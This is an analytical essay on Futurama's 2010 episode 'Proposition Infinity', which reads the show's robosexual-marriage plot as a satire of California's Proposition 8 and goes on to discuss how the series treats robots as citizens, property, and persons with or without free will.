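# Futurama's "Proposition Infinity": robosexual marriage and the rights of robots

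## Proposition 8 and Futurama's robot taboo before 2010

"Proposition Infinity" is an episode of the American animated comedy *Futurama* that the cable channel Comedy Central first broadcast on July 8, 2010. A woman, Amy Wong, and a robot, Bender, fall for each other and campaign for a ballot measure, Proposition Infinity (written "Proposition ∞"), that would legalize marriage between humans and robots. Characters in the series use "robosexual" for either partner in a romantic or sexual relationship between a human and a robot. The episode parodies the fight over Proposition 8, the measure by which California's voters banned same-sex marriage in November 2008. The infinity sign in the fictional measure's name is an 8 turned on its side.

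The story is therefore an allegory in which robot-human couples stand for same-sex couples, and reviewers in 2010 mostly read it that way. At the time, there seemed little reason to ask whether it was also about robots. The question had become more relevant by 2025 and 2026, when American legislators were writing bills to bar marriage to an AI.

### Robosexuals in the earlier series

Matt Groening, the creator of *The Simpsons*, developed *Futurama* with the writer David X. Cohen, and Fox aired the first episode on March 28, 1999. According to *Space Pilot 3000*, a page on the fan encyclopedia The Infosphere, Philip J. Fry, a pizza delivery boy in New York, falls into a freezing chamber on the last night of 1999 and wakes on December 31, 2999. He ends up at Planet Express, a delivery company that belongs to his distant nephew, the very old scientist Professor Farnsworth. Leela, who has one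 eye, flies the company's ship. Amy, the daughter of rich ranchers on Mars, and Bender, a robot who used to bend girders for a living and now mostly drinks and steals, also work there. Kif Kroker, a timid alien officer in Earth's space fleet, is Amy's boyfriend for much of the series.

Fox dropped the show in 2003. Four feature-length films came out on DVD from 2007 onward, and Comedy Central brought the series back in June 2010. "Proposition Infinity" was the fourth of the new episodes.

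The Infosphere traces the word "robosexual" to Futurama's first episode. Fry is delighted to have a robot for a best friend, which the 2004 Locus essay *Hey Sexy Mama, Wanna Kill All Humans?* describes as his childhood dream come true. Bender is willing but worries that people will take them for robosexuals, so if anyone asks, Fry is his debugger. Nobody explains the taboo, but the joke works without an explanation because it resembles a much older one about two men who fear that others will think they are a couple. The parallel with homosexuality was therefore present eleven years before the writers based a plot on it.

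The writers may not have coined "robosexual". In January 2019 Laurence Horn, a linguist at Yale, suggested it on a linguists' mailing list as an early candidate for word of the year, linking to a *New York Times* piece about sex robots. Buttitta (2019), in *Early WOTY candidate for the new year*, replied that *Futurama* had used the word long before.

The fullest early treatment of the taboo is "I Dated a Robot", which Fox aired on May 13, 2001. Fry is working through a list of things he has always wanted to do, including dating a celebrity. He downloads the actress Lucy Liu's personality from nappster.com, a parody of the music-sharing service Napster, and loads it into a blank robot. The robot projects Liu's image and is programmed to like him. They become inseparable, and his worried colleagues show him a film that everyone else saw at school.

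The film, sponsored by the Space Pope, imitates the instructional shorts of the 1950s. Its narrator says that human dating produces children and dating a robot does not, then makes a larger claim, which The Federalist's *‘Futurama’ Already Taught Us In 2001 Not To Date Robots* (2021) quotes: "All civilization was just an effort to impress the opposite sex." The narrator adds, "and sometimes the same sex". Teenagers with robot partners have nobody left to impress, so they stop bothering with work, sport and science. In the last scene, aliens destroy the Earth while its inhabitants are too busy kissing robots to defend it.

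The legal philosopher John Danaher, in a 2013 post for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, set out the reasoning as "the Futurama argument". In slightly different words it runs:

1. If people lose the motive to find a willing human partner, civilization will collapse.
2. A robot partner takes that motive away.
3. So if people start having sex with robots, civilization will collapse.

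Danaher calls this silly and hyperbolic but admits to half suspecting that there is something in it. The first premise is very hard to believe as it stands. People also work out of curiosity, for money or for their children, and many keep working after they have found a partner. The Federalist column, which takes the film's side, draws a milder version of the argument from the AI researcher Joanna Bryson. In a debate about sex robots, Bryson called dating an essential glue of society and worried that ever-better entertainment draws time and resources away from it. Her claim is about lost time and resources rather than collapse, and evidence could bear on it.

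The second premise depends on what the robot is like. It has some force for the Liu robot, which is made to adore its owner, but almost none for Bender, who is vain, rude and unreliable, and whose affection nobody could win by clicking on a download. So even if the argument worked, it would apply only to romances with obliging robots, and not to Amy's romance with Bender in 2010.

The writers also use the story to undercut the film. According to Futurama Wiki, another fan encyclopedia, the film presents robot dating as the cause of the destruction that viewers saw through the laboratory window in the first episode, while Fry lay frozen. But *Bender's Big Score*, the first of the DVD films, reveals that Bender was behind the first of those attacks on New York, for reasons unrelated to romance. Zack Handlen, who reviewed the 2001 episode for The A.V. Club in 2015, noted that civilization was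 evidently still standing, so perhaps sex with celebrity robots had not been such a big deal. The film also fails to persuade Fry, who goes back to kissing the robot, and the Professor regrets not having shown him a different film, about "electro-gonorrhea".

Bender objects more loudly than anyone, because he resents humans competing with robots like him for female robots. "Stay away from our women," he tells Fry. "You got metal fever, baby, metal fever!" (The wording comes from a file of quotations typed up by fans and hosted by FreeBSD, a software project.) "Metal fever" plays on "jungle fever", a slang term for attraction between black and white people, and Bender talks like Archie Bunker, the bigoted father in the 1970s sitcom *All in the Family*. The prejudice in this scene is modeled on hostility to interracial couples. The narrator's aside about the same sex also places gay courtship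 among the things that built civilization, so it is hard to read the 2001 episode as a story about homosexuality in particular. The writers used the robot taboo to represent whatever prejudice a given joke called for.

Bender is also a hypocrite, since he ends up with the real Lucy Liu's head, which survives in a jar. By then the crew has discovered that the company's full name is Kidnappster and that it steals celebrities' heads to copy them without permission. This is the one clear wrong in the plot, and Liu is its victim. The robot's moral position is less clear. It drops into a flat mechanical voice whenever it inserts a detail like Fry's name, which suggests a form letter more than a mind. But it also risks itself to save the whole group from an army of other Liu robots. Then the real Liu asks Fry to blank it, and he does. Handlen thought the moment had the rhythm of tragedy without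 the substance, and left open whether the robot had a will of its own. The Federalist column describes the robot without doubt as a set of programmed responses, and argues that a relationship needs two participants.

Cohen said on the DVD commentary for that season that the writers had tried to keep robosexual relationships taboo throughout the series. They largely succeeded, and Paste's 2010 review of "Proposition Infinity" said the show had long treated such relationships as "at the very least frowned upon". The taboo's strength varies with the needs of the plot. The Infosphere describes robosexuality as forbidden by Space Catholicism and by Robotology, the robots' own religion, but only discouraged by the government in 2001. Handlen wondered why Fry's friends had taken him to Nappster if they thought it so dangerous. The DVD films include robosexuals whom nobody bothers, among them Hedonismbot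 and his human servant Djambi. In the fantasy-world part of *Bender's Game* (2008), Amy's counterpart seduces Bender's.

### Proposition 8

A ballot measure is a proposed law that the public votes on directly. In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put one to a statewide vote, and a simple majority passes it without the legislature or the governor. This is true even of amendments to the state constitution, which needed 694,354 signatures to reach the ballot in 2008. The number in a name like "Proposition 8" only distinguishes the measure from others on the ballot.

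Californians had voted on same-sex marriage once before, in 2000, when Proposition 22 wrote a ban into ordinary state law. On May 15, 2008, the California Supreme Court ruled four to three in *In re Marriage Cases* that the ban violated the state constitution, and struck it down. Same-sex couples began to marry in mid-June, and about 18,000 married before the November election. One of the grooms was George Takei of *Star Trek*, who plays himself in the 2010 episode. Boucher's *Sulu gets hitched, Uhura weeps* describes his Buddhist ceremony, held in Los Angeles that September.

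Opponents of the ruling had meanwhile gathered signatures to amend the state constitution, on which the court had relied. Proposition 8 added one sentence to it: "Only marriage between a man and a woman is valid or recognized in California." The state attorney general titled the measure "Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" on the ballot. Much of the campaign for the measure was about children. In one television advertisement, a small girl comes home from school and tells her mother she learned how a prince married a prince. The measure passed on November 4, 2008, with 7,001,084 votes (52.2%) in favor and 6,401,482 (47.8%) against, by the Secretary of State's count.

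Couples and cities challenged the result in the state courts. In *Strauss v. Horton*, on May 26, 2009, the California Supreme Court upheld the amendment by six votes to one, but all seven justices agreed that it did not apply retroactively. The marriages of some 18,000 same-sex couples therefore remained valid under California law, although no other same-sex couples could marry there.

Two couples had by then filed a federal lawsuit, *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, arguing that Proposition 8 violated the United States Constitution. The state's leaders declined to defend the measure, so its sponsors did. They argued that marriage exists to channel procreation into stable families, and the narrator of the 2001 mock film starts from a similar premise. At a hearing in October 2009, the judge, Vaughn Walker, asked the sponsors' lawyer, Charles Cooper, how letting same-sex couples marry would harm that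 purpose. Cooper said this was not the legally relevant question and, when Walker pressed, answered, "I don't know. I don't know." The trial took place in January 2010, and closing arguments followed on June 16. Walker had not yet ruled when "Proposition Infinity" aired three weeks later.

Five states and Washington, D.C., allowed same-sex marriage in July 2010. Bishop therefore oversimplifies in *From Alcoholic Robots to Robosexuality*, a student essay on the series, by writing that it was illegal and socially taboo that year. Futurama's writers were joining a debate that was still unsettled.

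Walker ruled on August 4, 2010, 27 days after the broadcast, that Proposition 8 violated the federal guarantees of due process and equal protection. Appeals kept the ban in force for almost three more years. On June 26, 2013, in *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, the US Supreme Court held that the measure's sponsors had no standing to appeal because the ruling had not injured them personally. Walker's ruling therefore stood, and weddings resumed in California two days later. The Supreme Court extended the right to marry to same-sex couples in every state on June 26, 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Proposition 8's text stayed in California's constitution, without effect, until voters repealed it in November 2024 through Proposition 3, with about 63% in favor.

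### "Gathering Storm"

The National Organization for Marriage, a group that campaigns against same-sex marriage and had helped get Proposition 8 onto the ballot, released a one-minute television advertisement called "Gathering Storm" in April 2009. It deliberately released the advertisement within a week after Iowa's supreme court and Vermont's legislature opened marriage to same-sex couples.

People take turns speaking to the camera in front of computer-generated storm clouds and lightning. They say that a storm is coming and that they are afraid. They say advocates of gay marriage are concerned with more than what gay couples do among themselves, and want to bring the issue into other people's lives and take away their freedom. One speaker is a California doctor who must choose between faith and job, another belongs to a New Jersey church group that the government has punished, and a third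 is a Massachusetts parent whose son's school teaches that gay marriage is acceptable. At the end, they take comfort in a "rainbow coalition" coming together to protect marriage.

Many viewers found the advertisement funny. The Human Rights Campaign, a gay-rights organization, published audition footage in which actors stumbled through the supposedly personal lines. Stephen Colbert parodied the advertisement, the comedy site Funny or Die made a version with a celebrity cast, and the *New York Times* columnist Frank Rich called it an internet camp classic. *Futurama*'s writers gave the opponents of Proposition Infinity a similar advertisement fifteen months later.

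All three grievances were based on real cases, but two of the cases had little to do with marriage. The California doctors had refused to inseminate a lesbian patient years before any same-sex couple could marry in the state, and they lost in 2008 under a general law against discrimination by businesses. The New Jersey group, a Methodist association, lost a tax exemption on a seaside pavilion after it turned away a lesbian couple who wanted to hold a civil union there. The exemption had required the group to keep the pavilion open to the public, and New Jersey did not yet have same-sex marriage. The Massachusetts complaint had more to do with marriage. Parents in Lexington had sued over picture books with same-sex couples in them, including one that ended in a royal wedding, and a federal appeals court ruled against the parents in January 2008.

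## The 2010 episode and how its satire works

Michael Rowe wrote "Proposition Infinity" and Crystal Chesney-Thompson directed it. About two weeks before the broadcast, Cohen told Joel Keller of the website TV Squad that the writers wanted to avoid being "preachy" and to "history-proof" the episode, so that it would still work after the fight over Proposition 8 had ended. They would "futurize" a real issue by changing it until viewers were unlikely to hold a strong opinion about the version on screen. Few people in 2010 were for or against marriage between humans and robots. In a June 2010 interview with io9, *Secrets of Futurama's new season*, Cohen called it "the taboo marriage of the future" and named the episode as one of his favorites.

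The method resembles a thought experiment. Viewers judge marriage between humans and robots, on which they have no settled view, and may then notice that they have also judged gay marriage, on which they do. This works only if robots are a neutral substitute. A viewer might doubt, for example, that a robot could agree to a marriage, and that doubt would not apply to gay couples. So the writers had a reason to leave out whatever is peculiar to robots, although they did not always do so.

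### The affair, the parents and the camp

The police arrest Bender for covering the city in mosaic graffiti in the style of the French street artist Invader. Amy comes with Kif to bail him out and flirts with the other prisoners. Kif, tired of her taste for "bad boys", leaves her. Her friends take her to a theme restaurant to cheer her up. Bender insults her all evening, and the two end up in bed.

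They hide the relationship even from their colleagues, which satirizes the closet. In *Standing up for robosexuality*, a review for SocialistWorker.org, Kornegay (2010) notes jokes about "don't ask, don't tell". Under that policy, still in force when the episode aired, gay Americans could serve in the military only if they kept quiet about being gay.

The crew discovers the couple's secret on the planet Tornadus, while collecting tornado wind for the Professor's entry in a county fair. According to Futurama Wiki's *Proposition Infinity*, the crew sees Amy's and Bender's clothes whirling in the collecting tube and finds the lovers inside when the Professor switches off the machine. Most of their colleagues accept the news at once, but the Professor does not, and he reports Amy to her parents and Bender to his preacher.

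Amy's parents take her to their ranch on Mars and present her with one human suitor after another. A sign outside forbids "Brokebacking", after *Brokeback Mountain*, the 2005 film about two male sheepherders who fall in love. The sign briefly breaks the allegory by referring to gay men instead of robots. Fry rescues Amy by posing as her new boyfriend, as gay people have sometimes brought home a friend of the opposite sex to satisfy their families. The ruse works, and Amy remarks that her parents may be evil "but at least they're stupid".

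Bender gets Reverend Lionel Preacherbot, a robot minister, who calls robosexuality an abomination. The King James translation of Leviticus uses the same word when it forbids a man to "lie with" another man. Preacherbot's scripture forbids robots to lie down with humans, then also rules out standing up and "any angle in-between". The joke treats the biblical euphemism for sex as a rule about posture, so the other postures have to be banned too. The mention of angles suits Bender, whose old job was to bend girders to the correct angle. Preacherbot later bellows, "The only lies worth believing are the ones in the Bible!"

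He sends Bender to Camp Rectifier, a parody of conversion therapy camps, which are supposed to make gay people straight. A rectifier converts alternating current into direct current, and to rectify something is also to put it right. At the camp, robots roll around with human dolls, and the sight arouses Preacherbot. The Infosphere's *Robosexuality* notes that Fatbot, another inmate, dances intimately with a woman from the planet Amazonia in a later episode, so the treatment evidently failed on him. The parallel with gay people is weaker here than in the rest of the plot, because someone might be able to reprogram a robot.

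### The campaign

Amy and the crew free Bender, who proposes to her. When the Professor reminds them that robosexual marriage is illegal in New New York, they start a campaign to legalize it.

At a pride parade, the robots are broad gay stereotypes. Preacherbot is in the crowd. Futurama Wiki lists this as a mistake by the animators, but after the scene at the camp it could as easily be a joke. A man named Randy announces that his poodle has two daddies, a play on *Heather Has Two Mommies*, a picture book about a girl with lesbian parents.

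After the parade, Bender gives a speech about the kinds of couples who can already marry. One couple is a ghost and a horse. Another, representing interracial marriage, is two aliens from a 1969 episode of *Star Trek*. Each is black on one side and white on the other, in mirror image, and in the original they hate each other to the end. The speech is the nearest thing to an argument for the measure, since a law that already allows those marriages needs a reason to refuse robosexual marriage. Real supporters of same-sex marriage argued in the same way from *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 Supreme Court decision that struck down bans on interracial marriage.

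But the ghost and the horse make it a strange version of the argument. Opponents of same-sex marriage often warned that people would want to marry animals next. In the episode, someone has married an animal and nobody minds. A viewer who already supported same-sex marriage would take this as mockery of the warning, while an opponent could say it proves the warning right. The usual reply to the warning is that an animal cannot consent, but the joke can't accommodate that reply.

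Amy's colleagues support her for reasons of their own. Hermes, the Jamaican bureaucrat who manages Planet Express, shouts that they have to legalize it. When Amy tells him they are talking about robosexual marriage, he replies, "We're talking about lots of stuff." He means cannabis, which Californians were going to vote on legalizing in November 2010.

Kornegay also records that supporters carry signs reading "Stand up for equality!" while opponents' signs read "Fall down and be unable to get up for traditional marriage!" The second sign probably alludes to an American commercial for a medical alarm, famous for an old woman who has fallen and can't get up. High-Def Digest's *'Futurama' 6.04 Recap* describes a related joke in the episode, in which old people oppose the measure and young people mostly don't mind it. Exit polls on Proposition 8 had found a similar divide.

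The opponents' television advertisement, "No on Infinity", copies the National Organization for Marriage's "Gathering Storm". In it, they ask viewers to imagine the horrible things that will happen to their children if robosexual marriage becomes legal, and continue, "Then imagine we said those things, because we couldn't think of any." A mother adds that those things worry her. In *Futurama unleashes Bender in all his robosexual glory* (Gizmodo, 2010), a review for io9, Alasdair Wilkins wrote that the line had "the subtlety of a sledgehammer" and was funnier for it.

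The line is unfair as a description of "Gathering Storm." That advertisement named specific harms, though two of its three cases had little to do with marriage. The parody fits the federal lawsuit better, particularly Charles Cooper's "I don't know."

In *Futurama; 6ACV04 "Proposition Infinity" (open spoilers)*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one viewer wished the advertisement had shown a gay couple, or a human married to an alien, defending "traditional" marriage against the robots, instead of a conventional man and woman with children. That would have made a sharper point, because it would have shown people who had only recently won acceptance refusing it to the next group. It would also have been more about robots, since the opponents could no longer have been simple copies of the opponents of gay marriage.

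### The debate

Days before the vote, the measure is slumping in the polls and Amy has lost hope, but Bender is counting on a debate with the Professor, who leads the opposition. When Fox edited the episode for syndication, its censor cut Bender's boast "I'm our A in the Hole" and accepted a pun on "master debater" instead, according to SlashFilm's *A Joke From Futurama's Proposition Infinity Episode Fell Victim To Fox Censors*.

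George Takei's head, preserved in a jar, moderates the debate. Takei was among the first Californians to apply for a same-sex marriage license in 2008, so he was not a neutral moderator. Hester, who wrote about the season for NBC Connecticut, called the casting "a great touch".

Bender goes first and says how much he loves Amy, and the audience applauds. Takei is moved and says he has heard nothing so eloquent since his *Star Trek* co-star William Shatner explained why he couldn't pay him back.

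The Professor answers that he once loved a fellow scientist named Eunice and thought it would last forever, but forty-three years later he found her in bed with a robot. The audience is unimpressed, and Amy says he hates robosexuals only because he lost his girlfriend to a robot. While defending himself, he lets slip that Eunice was also a robot, named Unit 47, and that she left him for another robot. He had taken out his heartbreak on other robosexuals ever since. He withdraws his argument and supports the measure.

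Bender's speech counters the doubt that such couples can love each other, which some people had about gay couples. It does not address which loving couples the state should marry. The sponsors of Proposition 8 could have accepted everything Bender said about love and still held that marriage exists for procreation.

The Professor's story is a worse argument than Bender's. One unfaithful partner is no reason to forbid a whole class of marriages, since humans also steal each other's partners. The story becomes even less relevant once the truth comes out. The relationship he lost was itself robosexual, and it ended because of a romance between two robots, which Proposition Infinity does not cover. A ban on robosexual marriage would have stopped him from marrying Unit 47, but it would not have kept her from leaving him.

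So Amy wins the exchange fairly, but against a very weak opponent. The Professor never makes the 2001 film's argument that robot partners would take away people's reason to work, so nobody answers it. That argument would be just as good or bad if everyone who made it were secretly in love with a robot, because a person's motive for holding a belief does not settle whether the belief is true.

Motives do matter somewhat in American constitutional law, where dislike of a group is not enough to justify denying it equal treatment. Judge Walker ruled against Proposition 8 partly because, after examining the sponsors' other reasons, he found that only moral disapproval remained. But he heard witnesses first, whereas the episode's writers could decide for themselves that the Professor had no other reasons.

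Preacherbot and the Professor, the measure's two leading opponents, both turn out to be robosexual themselves. The Avocado's *Futurama, Season Six, Episode Four, "Proposition Infinity"* (2022) objects to this as a tired joke, and adds that such stories suggest that queer people are "largely oppressed by other queer people". The second objection is more serious. Some real preachers and politicians who condemned homosexuality turned out to be gay, but seven million Californians voted for Proposition 8, and very few of them can have been secretly gay. Most had religious or traditional views of marriage, or worried about schools, and the episode's portrayal of its opponents leaves these voters out.

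### The vote and the ending

The next day the measure passes by an overwhelming majority, making robosexual marriage legal. California's Proposition 8 had the opposite effect when it passed, banning same-sex marriages that were then legal. Supporters of same-sex marriage therefore used the slogan "No on 8", but in the episode "No on Infinity" comes from people who oppose robosexual marriage.

Cohen himself got this difference wrong in Uproxx's *David X. Cohen Discusses The Past, Present, And Legacy Of 'Futurama'*, a 2017 interview, where he recalled that Proposition 8 "was to legalize gay marriage". His fictional measure legalized robosexual marriage, while the real one banned gay marriage. He also remembered writing the episode while people were wondering whether the proposition would pass, but Comedy Central only ordered the new episodes in June 2009, seven months after the election. By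 then, the remaining uncertainty was whether the ban would survive in court.

When the episode aired, no American state had approved same-sex marriage by popular vote. Maine, Maryland and Washington were the first to do so, in November 2012. Maine's vote is the closest real parallel to Proposition Infinity, because supporters there had put the question on the ballot themselves.

Amy is delighted and says that she and Bender can now have a normal, monogamous marriage. When Bender hears the word "monogamous", he leaves her for two robot prostitutes. Kif wins her back by dressing as a bad boy, and they ride away on a motorcycle.

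This can seem to support opponents of same-sex marriage, some of whom claimed that gay men did not really want monogamy. Bender, the measure's chief campaigner, gives up on marriage as soon as he learns what it involves, which also undermines his speech in the debate. But he has been selfish since the first episode, and a right to marry doesn't depend on the character of the person who campaigned for it. Other robosexuals in New New York can still marry. Gizmodo argued that Bender was far too corrupt to be an effective mouthpiece "for even a worthy cause", and that this kept the episode from lecturing its audience.

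Morbo, a giant-headed green alien who reads the news, has the last word on the measure: "What's next? Gay robosexual marriage?" This mocks the slippery-slope argument, the claim that permitting one thing will lead step by step to permitting something worse. Morbo's next step combines two things that the audience has already been asked to accept, so it is hard to see as worse than either. He also reverses the order of the warnings people gave in 2010, in which gay marriage came first and led to something outlandish.

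Fans disagree about what the line implies about the law in 3010. The Infosphere cites it as evidence that same-sex robosexual couples still cannot marry. Kornegay believes ordinary gay marriage is commonplace by then. Both could be right, but the writers probably cared more about the joke than a consistent legal code.

Early in 2011, while Maryland's legislature was debating a same-sex marriage bill, a Republican activist there made the warning in earnest. He predicted that once artificial intelligence was advanced enough, people would be considering "whether or not people can marry their androids". The American Prospect's *Robosexual Marriage Will Destroy America* compared the remark to the episode and called it a case of life imitating *Futurama* imitating life. Both the activist and Cohen's writers used androids as an example that nobody yet took seriously, but he expected his listeners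 to find the idea absurd and turn against gay marriage because of it, while the writers were counting on viewers to find it harmless.

### Reception

About two million households watched the first broadcast. Its rating among adults aged 18 to 49 was 1.0, or about 1% of that age group, down a tenth of a point from the week before. The basketball player LeBron James announced his move to Miami on live television the same evening, and his announcement dominated cable viewing.

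Most reviewers liked the episode. Zack Handlen gave it an A− in The A.V. Club and wrote that this was the series he had been missing for years, "occasionally cruel, and bizarrely sincere". Gizmodo called it a triumph and said the satire made up in viciousness for what it lacked in subtlety. It complained mainly that the ending, which restores the old couples in about twenty seconds, "feels like a cop-out".

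Paste also disliked the return to the status quo, more than it disliked the metaphor, which it found heavy-handed but not very harmful to the rest of the show. It called the episode the best of the season so far and asked for fewer stories about current events. High-Def Digest found the parts with a message tiresome. On the Straight Dope board, one viewer laughed a lot but voted against the episode because cartoons had become too political, and acknowledged the irony. Cohen's method had not worked on that viewer. Moving the issue a thousand years ahead does little to disguise it when the advertisement and the name of the measure both clearly refer to California.

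Robert Canning of IGN enjoyed the jokes about gay marriage but called the story "incredibly hollow". He thought Bender and Amy seemed to be together only because the plot required it, and he found Fry's romance with the Lucy Liu robot more natural. This criticism bears on whether the episode is about robots. Fry's attachment to a machine programmed to like him raises its own problems, which the 2001 story spends time on. Bender and Amy's relationship has to represent same-sex relationships, so the script gives it few features beyond other people's objections to it.

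The Avocado, which rated the episode "bad", also thought the writers had discarded Amy's relationship with Kif for easy jokes, though it praised the dialogue and the tornado sequence. Its most useful point, which it credits to a commenter named Raven Wilder, is that *Futurama*'s comedy about robot versions of human things often comes from how badly the metaphor fits. Preacherbot's rule about angles and the camp named after an electrical component are funny because robots are not people.

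## What the series says about robots as persons

Nobody in the campaign over Proposition Infinity argues that a robot has no mind, can't consent, or is somebody's property, though a real-life opponent of human-robot marriage would probably start with objections like these. Zoidberg, the lobster-like alien who works as Planet Express's doctor, has a line about only one consenting adult, which Gizmodo called fantastic. But it is a passing joke, and the Professor doesn't take up the point in the debate.

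These objections would matter because marriage is an agreement that both partners must understand and be able to refuse. This is why courts can annul a marriage that one partner entered under threat. Marriage also brings rights and duties, such as inheritance. A robot would need legal personhood, the capacity to have rights and duties in law, to hold them.

Legal personhood and the capacity to consent both differ from moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake. A company is a legal person and can own a building, but it can't marry, and nobody wrongs the company itself by closing it down. A small child is a legal person and matters morally but can't consent to marriage. Most people think a dog matters morally too, though the law treats it as property. So showing that a robot has one of the three does not show that it has the others.

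### The civil standing of robots

Robots in *Futurama* have most of the rights of citizens. In "A Head in the Polls" (1999), Fry asks whether Bender can't vote because he's a robot, and Bender says it's because he is a convicted felon, so robots with clean records can presumably vote. In "The Honking" (2000), Bender inherits a castle from his uncle. Robots also earn a living, and Bishop lists some who act, practice medicine, preach or enforce the law. They have a religion, Robotology, with a hell in an abandoned amusement park in New Jersey.

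Robots also stand trial for crimes. In "Insane in the Mainframe" (2001), Bender and Fry are tried together for a bank robbery that another robot, Roberto, committed. According to The Infosphere's *New New York v. Fry and Bender*, Judge Whitey sends both of them to an institute for criminally insane robots, although Fry is human.

But most robots are also products. Mom, a ruthless industrialist who plays a sweet old lady in public, runs the company that builds them, often for a single task. In "Fear of a Bot Planet" (1999), Bender is tired of robots being treated like second-class citizens, according to Wikipedia's *Fear of a Bot Planet*, and joins a planet of robots who hate humans. In "Overclockwise" (2011), Mom sues the Professor and his young clone, Cubert, for breaking the license agreement on Bender. Judge Whitey, who once tried Bender as a defendant, presides and now treats him as an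 exhibit. According to The Infosphere's *Mom v. Farnsworth*, he asks the two to produce the bending unit and, when they can't, fines them $10,000 a day until they do.

The series has enough of this material that Patric Verrone, a co-producer with a legal background, gave a talk called "Bender's Law" at Stanford Law School in April 2013. Darling (2013), in *We Robot Conference 5*, warmly recommended the talk. The writers don't seem to have worked out a consistent legal code, though, and treat a robot as a citizen or an appliance depending on which is funnier.

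Moral status comes up more directly in "Ghost in the Machines" (2011). During a parade, Fry has to choose between saving a man and a robot, and he saves the man. Pop Thruster's *Futurama, "Ghost in the Machines"* (2024) describes how Bender then learns that his best friend values human lives above robot lives, and heads for a suicide booth. Fry has lived with Bender for years and considers him a friend, but that hasn't settled how much he thinks a robot's life is worth.

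### "Obsoletely Fabulous"

"Obsoletely Fabulous", which Fox aired on July 27, 2003, opens at a robot trade show with a soul detector at the door that looks like an airport metal detector. It stays silent for Bender and beeps for Fry, and a man charges him ten dollars.

In New New York, the soul detector's result only decides who pays for a ticket, but a working soul detector ought to matter more than that. The legal scholar Brian Frye (2017), in *The Lion, the Bat & the Thermostat*, argues that whether robots can have the rights of persons probably depends on which theory of mind is true. On a dualist theory, which holds that a mind is something over and above the physical body, a robot can have rights if it has a soul. On a reductionist theory, it can have rights if it is conscious, and the detector might be measuring nothing relevant. The writers also didn't stick to the detector's result,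 since Bender dies in "Ghost in the Machines" and continues as a ghost.

At the show, Mom unveils Robot 1-X, a hovering white robot that outperforms Bender at everything, and the Professor buys one. Bender refuses its help. In The Infosphere's *Transcript:Obsoletely Fabulous*, Leela tells him that 1-X is "just a tool to make your life easier", like a socket wrench, and doesn't seem to notice that she is saying this to a robot. 1-X refers to "our owners", implying that Bender has owners too. The Professor says Bender needs an upgrade to be compatible with 1-X, and Bender, crying, gives in.

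Roberto is ahead of Bender in line at the factory. His parole officer won't return his stabbing knife until he gets the upgrade, but Roberto hates the 1-X robots so much that he is sure the upgrade won't affect him. A technician throws a switch, and Roberto loves them. Bender asks what happened to his enthusiasm for stabbing them. "I'm past that," Roberto says. Bender protests that the technician has taken away Roberto's "robo-humanity". When Bender's turn comes, he shouts that he has changed his mind and jumps out of the window.

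Bender washes up on an island of outdated robots, trades his metal body for a wooden one and leads the others in a war on technology. Their attack on Planet Express traps his friends behind a fire. His wooden body burns as he tries to reach them, and he has to ask 1-X for help. He then wakes up, still on the upgrade machine, and announces that the 1-X robots are his friends. The upgrade had made him dream the whole adventure. "Everyone experiences the upgrade differently," says the technician, who dismisses Bender's questions about whether anything is real.

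The machine gave Bender both a new opinion and a story that justified it, so it seemed to him that experience had taught him he was wrong. Even his refusal may have been part of the dream, because the technician had thrown the switch before Bender shouted. His approval of the upgrade afterward is therefore no evidence that he consented, since he would probably have approved of anything they installed.

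### "Free Will Hunting"

Cohen wrote "Free Will Hunting", which aired on August 8, 2012. One morning Bender puts on a pair of nerd glasses, and a student mistakes him for another student. Within minutes of screen time, he enrolls in college, takes a loan from the Robot Mafia, joins a gang, becomes addicted to a robot drug called Spark and mugs some Girl Scouts. The Avocado's *Futurama, Season Eight, Episode Nine, “Free Will Hunting”* (2023) gives the charges as petty larceny, "possession of something analogous to drugs" and "assault with a smelly weapon".

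Bender's lawyer is a giant chicken, whose speech imitates Atticus Finch's address to the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The chicken argues that a defendant is guilty only of what he freely chose to do, and that Bender cannot be guilty because a robot does whatever its programming makes it do. The judge agrees and acquits him. Finch asked a jury to treat a black man as everyone's equal before the law, whereas the chicken wins by denying that Bender is the sort of being who can be guilty. Gizmodo's *Futurama finally shows us Bender’s one actual ideal* describes Bender as horrified.

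The Infosphere's *Free Will Hunting* gives the rest of the plot. Bender joins a robot monastery, where the abbot advises him to find happiness in his programming. He then discovers a slot in his forehead for a "free will unit", in case anyone ever invents one. He returns to Earth and asks Fry and Leela to help him break into Mom's company, because he can't decide on his own to commit a crime. The Professor had built a unit years ago and hidden it inside a Bender action figure. He also designed the operating system of all Mom's robots and made them unable to pick up the unit or harm him. Bender tries both, fails and bursts into tears. The Professor feels guilty and gives him the unit, and Bender tests it by shooting the Professor. Bender goes back to court, which finds him guilty because this time he had free will. He celebrates as he is dragged away.

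The philosopher David Gunkel, in a 2022 podcast interview on Podchaser, distinguishes a moral agent, whom others can blame or praise, from a moral patient, whom others can wrong. Bender wants to be recognized as an agent so badly that he is happy to go to prison for it. Neither trial addresses whether he is a patient. A robot without free will might still suffer, and a court that acquitted it would still have to decide how people may treat it.

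The court's reasoning is weak. If an act is unfree because a program caused it, then an act caused by a human brain looks unfree too, and Fry would be as innocent as Bender. Many philosophers think someone is free if they act on their own reasons and can respond to new ones. By that standard, Bender was free before anyone opened the slot in his forehead. CliqueClack's *Bender and the philosophy of free will* (2012) makes the related complaint that earlier seasons had offered little proof that robots lack free will. The Infosphere also notes that nobody had used this defense at a robot's trial before.

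Fans there have also found a problem with the conviction. When the gun doesn't fire at first, Bender flips the switch on the unit, and only then notices that the gun's safety is on. If robots without free will can't touch the unit, it must already have been on when he flipped the switch. He would then have turned it off before firing, and the court may have convicted him of a shooting he couldn't help.

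Bender had no free will unit in 2010, so by the first court's logic he could not have freely proposed to Amy in "Proposition Infinity". But marriage law requires, roughly, that both people understand what they are doing and that nobody has forced or deceived them, which a court can judge without settling the problem of free will. Bender could pass that test, since he understands what "monogamous" means and leaves when he hears it.

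### Stand-ins or persons

On one reading, almost none of this belongs in an interpretation of the 2010 episode, because its robots represent gay people and it is no more about machines than *Animal Farm* is about pigs. Cohen's stated method of moving a real dispute to a subject on which viewers have no strong opinions supports this reading, as does the critical literature. In an essay in *Futurama and Philosophy* (Young and Lewis, 2013), quoted by Bishop, Brian Onishi writes that the series' picture of robosexuality "comically mirrors some current attitudes toward homosexuality". CinemaBlend's *Futurama Watch* treats even "Free Will Hunting" this way, with robots as a stand-in for humanity's questions about its own free will.

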